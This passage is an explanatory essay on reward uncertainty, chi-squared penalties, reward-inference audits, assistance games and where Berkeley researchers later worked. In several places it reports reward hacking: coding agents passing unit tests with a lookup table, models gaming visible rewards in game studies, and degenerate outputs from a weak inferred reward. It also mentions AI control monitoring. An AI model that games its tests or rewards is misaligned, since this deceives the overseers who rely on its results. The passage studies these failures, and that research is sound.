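If the expression in parentheses is positive, the true reward must have risen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the proxy's original units, the penalty's coefficient is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the penalty is smaller for a better proxy.

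This penalty is much harsher than the KL penalty on answers the base policy almost never gives. In the earlier example, a reward model wrongly scored a strange answer at 1,000, and training made that answer more common, from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL penalty offset almost none of the gain of 10. If the strange answer is really worth 0, and all other scores are right and have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then the correlation is about 0.71, the coefficient is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. The new penalty is $\sqrt{100}=10$, which cancels the whole gain.

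The calculation requires a correlation that nobody can measure exactly, because it involves the true reward. A developer who checked a few thousand ordinary answers would probably never see the strange one. The proxy would then look perfect, so the formula would set the penalty to zero. The researchers tried a range of coefficients and reported the best.

The RLHF experiments used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, with five training runs for each method.

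| Training method | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| Proxy with no penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Proxy with KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Proxy with chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, though the chi-squared results were more consistent.

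The method made a bigger difference in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, staying close to it each time, yet push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range over time. Penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its actions, prevented this. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, this is equivalent to penalizing changes in actions alone. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, a group that now includes the coding agents developers train on unit tests.

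A strong chi-squared penalty, like Lavaland's worst-case planner, discourages unfamiliar behavior even when that behavior is good. This is a serious drawback for reasoning models, which developers train hoping they will find solutions the original model would rarely produce.

### Inferring rewards from finished models

Some researchers now also apply reward inference after training, asking what reward would explain a trained language model's behavior. This does not slow down the original training.

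Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept a full posterior. They took six language models with between 70 million and about 1 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to make their text less toxic. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew what the audit should find. They then had the original and trained versions of each model continue the same prompts, and treated every pair as a comparison that the trained version had won. With $\phi(o)$ as a list of numbers representing text $o$ and $\theta^\top\phi(o)$ as its reward, the posterior is

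$$P(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_i\sigma\Big(\alpha\,\theta^\top\big[\phi(o_i^+)-\phi(o_i^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $o_i^+$ comes from the trained version, $o_i^-$ from the original, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a normal prior on the weights. Bou and colleagues approximated the posterior with a normal distribution and updated it in five rounds, each using a fifth of the data.

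The posterior narrowed with every round for the largest model, Llama-3.2-1B, and predictions became more accurate. The researchers then used the posterior mean as a reward to retrain the original model. Rewards from the second and later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier had. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. More evidence prevented reward hacking here, but the researchers did not test whether using the first posterior cautiously would also have prevented it.

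They also reported a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about a text's reward and its distance from the training data. Part of this correlation is built into the model, because the variance of a linear reward grows as a text's features move away from the average. They acknowledged that linear rewards may be too simple for complex behavior, and that their tests used small models and a classifier instead of human judgment.

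In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and reconstructed a single reward. They gave a neural network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and taught it to pick out the trained model's answer by scoring it highest. If the network scores that answer at 2 and the others at 0, its predicted probability of the right choice is $e^2/(e^2+4)$, or about 65%. As in DPO, the normalizing constant cancels.

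They tested this with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88% of pairwise comparisons. A new model trained on the reconstructed reward was hard to distinguish from the original trained model, and GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers 46 to 49% of the time.

Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into interpretable features, such as padding and stock refusal phrases. Penalizing the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. To find these features, they needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of the specific hack. They also noted that the method works only after training, when a developer has already paid to train a flawed model.

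Both methods start with a model's behavior and recover the reward that shaped it. That reward is the proxy, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to infer what the designer meant. A perfect audit of a model trained on the three prime-number tests might reveal that the reward was for passing tests, but someone would still have to recognize that this wasn't the goal. The audits could make that easier, though neither project shows a company using one on a product.

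### Reading instructions for their intent

Companies also describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When a request is unclear, the assistant should consider how bad a wrong guess would be before deciding whether to ask. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, asks the model to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also tells the model that, when it meets an obstacle in a long task, such as a failed test, admitting that the task can't be done as specified is better than bypassing a safeguard.

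These rules resemble the Berkeley proposal. Suppose a user asks Claude to make the three prime-number tests pass. Someone who wants a working function and someone who only wants to see the tests pass might write the same request, so a sensible reader relies on the background knowledge that most people want working code. The house-sitter should treat the July note the same way.

But neither document contains a likelihood, a prior or a posterior. The companies describe the inference in words, and the models learn it from training. A developer can't see what probability the model assigns to each interpretation, or check that it asks questions at the right level of doubt. The resemblance also isn't evidence that the rules came from inverse reward design, since people interpreted one another's instructions this way long before anyone wrote it as an equation.

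The rules also guide how a finished model interprets a user's request, while inverse reward design would change how the reward is interpreted during training. A company could adopt the rules and still train on unit tests taken literally. Training would then work against the rules, because every reward for producing a table of answers would teach the model to do what the rules are meant to prevent.

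Evidence is mixed on whether a written statement of intent changes behavior. In BAITBENCH, a prompt that stressed valid results reduced reward hacking by only about 6 percentage points. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found a larger effect in a simple boat-racing game, where the visible reward came from arrow tiles and a hidden score measured progress around the track. Telling one Qwen model that the goal was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A version of the model that reasons before acting scored 48 without being told the goal, apparently because it worked out the task from the layout.

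The same study shows that good behavior can easily look like good inference. In another game, the reasoning model earned a high hidden score for not resisting interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that shut it down for an object to collect. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible rewards, the gap between those rewards and the hidden scores grew. The models settled on strategies that already earned high rewards before they discovered the safer ones.

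## 2017–2026: Former Berkeley researchers and the routes their ideas took

OpenAI and Anthropic ask their assistants, in written rules, to work out what the user wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described the same situation mathematically at Berkeley in 2016, when they proposed assistance games. Several researchers who worked on assistance games or inverse reward design later joined companies that train language models, so those companies had staff who knew the ideas well.

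### A game with one informed player

In an assistance game, the shared reward depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the human knows. The human and the assistant try to maximize

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The assistant chooses its actions from what it has seen so far, including everything the human has done. The 2016 paper called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

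Suppose the house-sitter arrives a week before the owner leaves. The owner waters the fern on Monday and not again until Friday, so the sitter can infer that daily watering isn't the goal. The owner could also press a finger into the soil before each watering, even when they know it is dry. This takes an extra moment but teaches the sitter what to check, which is worthwhile because both want a healthy plant.

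In RLHF, labelers judge answers during training, and the finished assistant has no built-in reason to keep learning what a particular user wants. An assistant in an assistance game learns about the user's goal while it works, so it has a reason to ask questions.

Once researchers fix a model of how the human acts, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner can't see part of the situation, in this case the human's goal. Exact planning is feasible only for small POMDPs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's inferences also depend on the human's entire way of acting, because an action reveals little if the person would have done the same with a different goal. The paper uses an explicit Bayesian posterior, and its running example is a block-building task with two possible target shapes.

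### Uncertainty inside a learned program

Rohin Shah, who worked on active and multitask inverse reward design as a Berkeley PhD student, thinks highly of assistance games as a framework but has explained why he doesn't work on them. If engineers built advanced AI from explicit planning and search, they could write in a distribution over goals and a rule for updating it. In deep learning, training searches for a program that does well on a loss function, and that program does the intelligent work. For the assistant to be safe in the way the Berkeley group wanted, the program would have to keep track of its own uncertainty about what people want, and designers don't know how to build that in. They can only constrain the program's behavior on the training inputs, and many programs behave the same way on those.

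Suppose every training request of fewer than ten words is ambiguous and every longer one is clear. One program infers the user's possible meanings and asks for clarification when they call for different answers. Another counts the words and asks for clarification when there are fewer than ten. Both earn full reward in training, but the second will guess when a user writes a long, ambiguous request. Alice's lava-free maps had the same limitation, since they too could not distinguish a program that had learned the intended behavior from one that had not.

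Shah's argument is about uncertainty that the assistant itself must have, so it doesn't apply to an ensemble of reward models, which developers build separately from the assistant. It gives good reason to doubt that training alone will produce an assistant that reasons as the theory says it should, but it doesn't explain why developers train against a single reward model.

Shah considers assistance games compatible with deep learning. He separates the question of what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from the question of how to make it do that, which deep learning addresses. Developers can therefore use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he and several colleagues did in a paper. He works mostly on the second question because he considers it more pressing. When a critic cited him as evidence that most people now saw research on assistance games as irrelevant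 to modern deep learning, Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students, followed the critic's links and found that they did not support the claim. Shah agreed that the claim misrepresented him.

Alex Turner, a former research fellow at CHAI, told Filan he thought, with moderate confidence, that assistance games were mostly irrelevant. Filan disagreed, arguing that researchers can use deep learning for assistance games as well as for anything else. This is a fair reply, because developers can't put honesty or helpfulness into a network by hand either, yet they train for both.

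### A post-mortem on the assistive bandit

In 2026 Lawrence Chan published a retrospective on his first machine-learning paper, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), which he began as an intern at CHAI in 2017. Hadfield-Menell suggested the topic. CIRL assumes that people know their own goals, but someone who has never eaten durian may not know whether they like it. In the paper's model, a human repeatedly suggests one of several options, a robot chooses that option or another, and the human finds out how good the result is.

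The main result was that a robot can fail permanently if it ignores that the human is still learning what they like. Suppose someone who has never tried durian asks for bread three times. A robot that treats these requests as settled preferences might serve bread from then on. The person would never discover that they love durian, so their later requests would not correct the robot.

Modeling the human's learning makes the robot's problem much larger. Suppose a person either likes or dislikes each of three foods. There are eight possible goals, and an ordinary CIRL robot keeps a probability for each. If the person is unsure what they like, and their confidence about each food can take 11 levels, there are 1,331 possible states of mind, and the robot needs a probability distribution over those too.

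The POMDP solvers of the time tracked such beliefs explicitly and handled large ones badly. Chan instead used deep reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. He ran a conventional solver for hours to check that the network's behavior was optimal in some of the environments. Anything the network had inferred about the human was in its internal state rather than in an explicit list of probabilities, as one would expect from Shah's argument.

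Chan doesn't think anyone in AI safety really built on the paper. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory either. By 2022 the usual method was to train a network against a reward model. Chan calls this much cruder than CIRL, because no human acts alongside the AI and nothing represents people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

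The difficulty he describes existed well before InstructGPT, so it could have influenced the companies' choices. His judgment that the theory was unfruitful is harder to check. It deserves some weight because he is criticizing his own work. But he also thinks his paper's setting may have been too simple to be interesting, and researchers might have learned more from a richer one.

### Scaling up in Minecraft

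The strongest reply to the objection that assistance games don't scale came from Berkeley. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made a simplified version of Minecraft in which a human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The 11 by 10 by 10 grid and ten block types allow more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

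This scoring gives the assistant a reason to be careful without a special rule for caution. If a block has a 30% chance of being right, placing it earns −0.4 on average, so waiting is better. At 80%, it earns 0.6.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After extensive adjustment, the best version built about 7% of the house. They suspected that PPO was struggling to learn both what the human wanted and what to do about it at once, because the reward was noisy.

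Their algorithm separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, and uses one recurrent network with four outputs:

- which actions look promising;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- how likely each block type is at each location in the finished house;
- what the human will probably do next.

The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, using the last output to simulate the human. It scores each step by its average reward over the possible goals:

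$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta}R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history after the step, and $\hat p$ is the network's probability for each goal. Adding up $10^{400}$ terms is infeasible, but the reward depends on one block at a time, so 11,000 probabilities are enough, ten for each of the 1,100 locations. In simulation the true plan is known, and training penalizes the network for giving it a low probability. The network learns to approximate a posterior without applying Bayes' rule at every step.

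Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others. One learned only to predict human builders' actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts what programmers will type. The other had further training on examples from a human expert, like the supervised stage of RLHF. The table gives results with a simulated human and ratings from 16 real people.

| Assistant | Simulated human's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
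|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Supervised tuning | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of its behaviors impressed them, especially its response to corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. However, participants could see the plan, so the study did not test Chan's problem, in which people don't yet know what they want.

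The study also had no full RLHF baseline. RLHF would have required people to compare single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The results show that deep learning can solve a large assistance game, but not that the resulting assistant is better than one trained with RLHF.

Two more tests are relevant to Shah's argument. An assistant without the network's memory built essentially nothing, so the full version must have been gathering evidence over time. But the trained assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search and let it act directly on the network's first output. Developers can still read its probabilities for the goal, which they can't do with most language models, but they can't be sure that its actions depend on those probabilities.

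The researchers also found a weakness in the usual Bayesian model of people. They trained two simulated humans to pursue the goal efficiently, one of which approximated the noisy rationality that Berkeley's methods often assume. Both simulated humans predicted real players' actions badly and led to the least helpful assistants. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions. Inverse reward design makes an assumption similar to noisy rationality about designers.

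### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train a language model this way. Messages would be the actions, and the possible goals would be a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play a user with a particular task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. A clarifying question could then lead to a higher reward several turns later, unlike in InstructGPT's training. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user.

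This recipe would make the assistant uncertain about what the user wants, but training would treat the task description or test suite as the true reward. A lookup table of the three tested primes would still receive full reward, so the recipe does not address the concern behind inverse reward design.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant in a similar way. It removes details from complete requests and lets the assistant ask a simulated user about them. The reward is the share of hidden details that a judge finds in the final result, so recovering three of four earns 0.75. Some simulated users are less patient and answer fewer questions. An assistant can earn a high reward without explicitly representing a posterior.

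Researchers can also keep the posterior outside the language model. In 2021 Shah suggested that assistance games are most useful for thinking about how a system should behave once people are using it, since people are absent from most of its training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory at that stage, with no additional training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system turns the scores into probabilities, simulates the user's possible answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

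Suppose "make the usual breakfast" means eggs with probability 60% and porridge with probability 40%. The right breakfast is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0.2, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Making eggs immediately is worth 0.68 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. But if the assistant can propose eggs before cooking, and a correction by the user subtracts 0.15, proposing is worth 0.94 on average, so the assistant should do that instead of asking.

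The system satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences on a benchmark of household tasks, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

This design avoids much of Shah's objection, because the probabilities are in a program that developers write themselves. It still relies on a language model to generate the possible meanings, score how well they fit and estimate the reward of each action. If the model never generates what the user actually wants, the posterior can't include it. The tests also used simulated users.

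*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated game between a human and an assistant, in which only the human sees the relevant facts and the assistant sees only the human's actions. The algorithms approach $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best joint plan would have earned, and guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. These are worst-case results, and an assistant may do better when building houses in Minecraft, because the houses have regularities that make them easier to predict.

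Some researchers prefer not to infer goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program and stop where the human has a real choice to make. The method picks the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. The assistant would write a programmer's boilerplate and leave them the design decisions. This needs no model of what the person wants, but it gives up the help that a correct inference would allow.

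### Where the researchers went

The Berkeley group had a link to OpenAI from the start. Abbeel, who co-wrote both the CIRL and inverse reward design papers, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Christiano and colleagues also linked their method to CIRL in their 2017 paper. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew about the Berkeley work when they developed RLHF, so ignorance of it can't explain why they later trained on a single reward estimate.

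The table lists later moves and what each person appears to have brought along.

| Researcher | Later position | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | DeepMind intern, then founder of FAR AI | Reward uncertainty, as research |
| Anca Dragan | Google DeepMind, while still a Berkeley professor | A related concern: choosing the right objective |
| Rohin Shah | Google DeepMind | A related concern: making AI do what people intend |
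| Smitha Milli | Meta's FAIR laboratory | A related concern: objectives for systems that interact with people |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | A related concern: manipulation and deception |
| Sam Toyer, Olivia Watkins | OpenAI | The people, as far as public records show |
| Michael Dennis | Google DeepMind | The person, as far as public records show |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Reward uncertainty, but within academia |

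Gleave took reward uncertainty furthest into a company's research. He tested ensembles at DeepMind with Geoffrey Irving as a senior co-author. Irving was leading the company's scalable alignment team by the time of *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. But the experiment found little benefit, which gave DeepMind a reason to be skeptical of the method.

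Dragan became a director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to FAR AI's profile *Anca Dragan*. In her July 2025 talk *What to optimize for*, she traced her interest in deciding what a system should optimize from robot arms to Google's Gemini models. She considers that decision harder than the optimization itself, and said her Berkeley experience was proving useful for Gemini. The abstract of an undated talk listed on Podchaser, *AI Agents That Do What We Want*, is closer to CIRL. It describes the objective as hidden, with researchers learning about it from people's actions, comparisons and words. Neither abstract mentions a posterior in Gemini's training. Dragan also continued this research at Berkeley, where she co-wrote AssistanceZero and *Correlated Proxies*.

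Shah was at DeepMind by the time of the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, and he now leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety. His CHAI biography says he moved toward specifying good behavior in ways other than reward functions, which is one reason he would have moved away from reward posteriors.

Milli, a co-author of the inverse reward design paper, studies how to choose objectives for systems such as social media feeds. Carroll joined OpenAI's safety team to work on deception and oversight, according to MATS's *Micah Carroll*. At Berkeley he had played the human expert in the AssistanceZero study and researched how AI systems can influence the people whose feedback trains them. A posterior over fixed preferences can miss this influence, because a system that changes what people want also changes the evidence of what they want.

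Hadfield-Menell discussed CIRL and inverse reward design on AXRP (2021) shortly before he joined MIT. He described assistance games as a tool for analyzing how people convey their goals to machines. He said that developers of large language models make only hundreds of decisions about training data for models with vastly more parameters. He wanted them to ask whether those decisions convey enough about what people want, which a company could do without computing a posterior.

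### Influence and its limits

Shah said that Berkeley's CHAI did a lot of the early work on RLHF, and that this reflects well on Russell, who had called for AI to move away from fixed, hand-written rewards. But he thought it unlikely that CIRL did much to shape today's assistants, even though ChatGPT and Claude resemble what the theory recommended. He said this made the research look less useful in hindsight.

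Shah's first statement is true only in a broad sense. CHAI researchers did help develop methods for learning rewards from people, but most of the papers that led to InstructGPT came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and Bayesian work on comparisons predates CHAI. Shah was also defending his former adviser. His second statement is more persuasive because it counts against research he had worked on himself, but it is still one person's estimate, and he was not at OpenAI when it designed InstructGPT. Christiano and colleagues' reference to CIRL shows that they saw the connection, but not that they would have done anything differently without CIRL.

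Moving to a company also doesn't give a researcher control over how it trains its models. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, many languages and following instructions. A change meant to improve safety can have unexpected effects on any of them, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Most of the tools for fixing problems after release, such as filters that can target particular prompts, don't change the model itself. He said his team had plenty of ideas and mainly needed people to implement them.

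This problem would be hardest to solve for a penalty on uncertain rewards, because the penalty would change the model itself. Its supporters would have to show that it improved safety without harming the other requirements, and that it should take priority over other safety measures. Shah didn't discuss reward uncertainty in this context, but when Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, he chose Redwood Research's work on AI control, which studies how to monitor and restrict models that might be untrustworthy. Developers can add a monitor to a finished model without retraining it.
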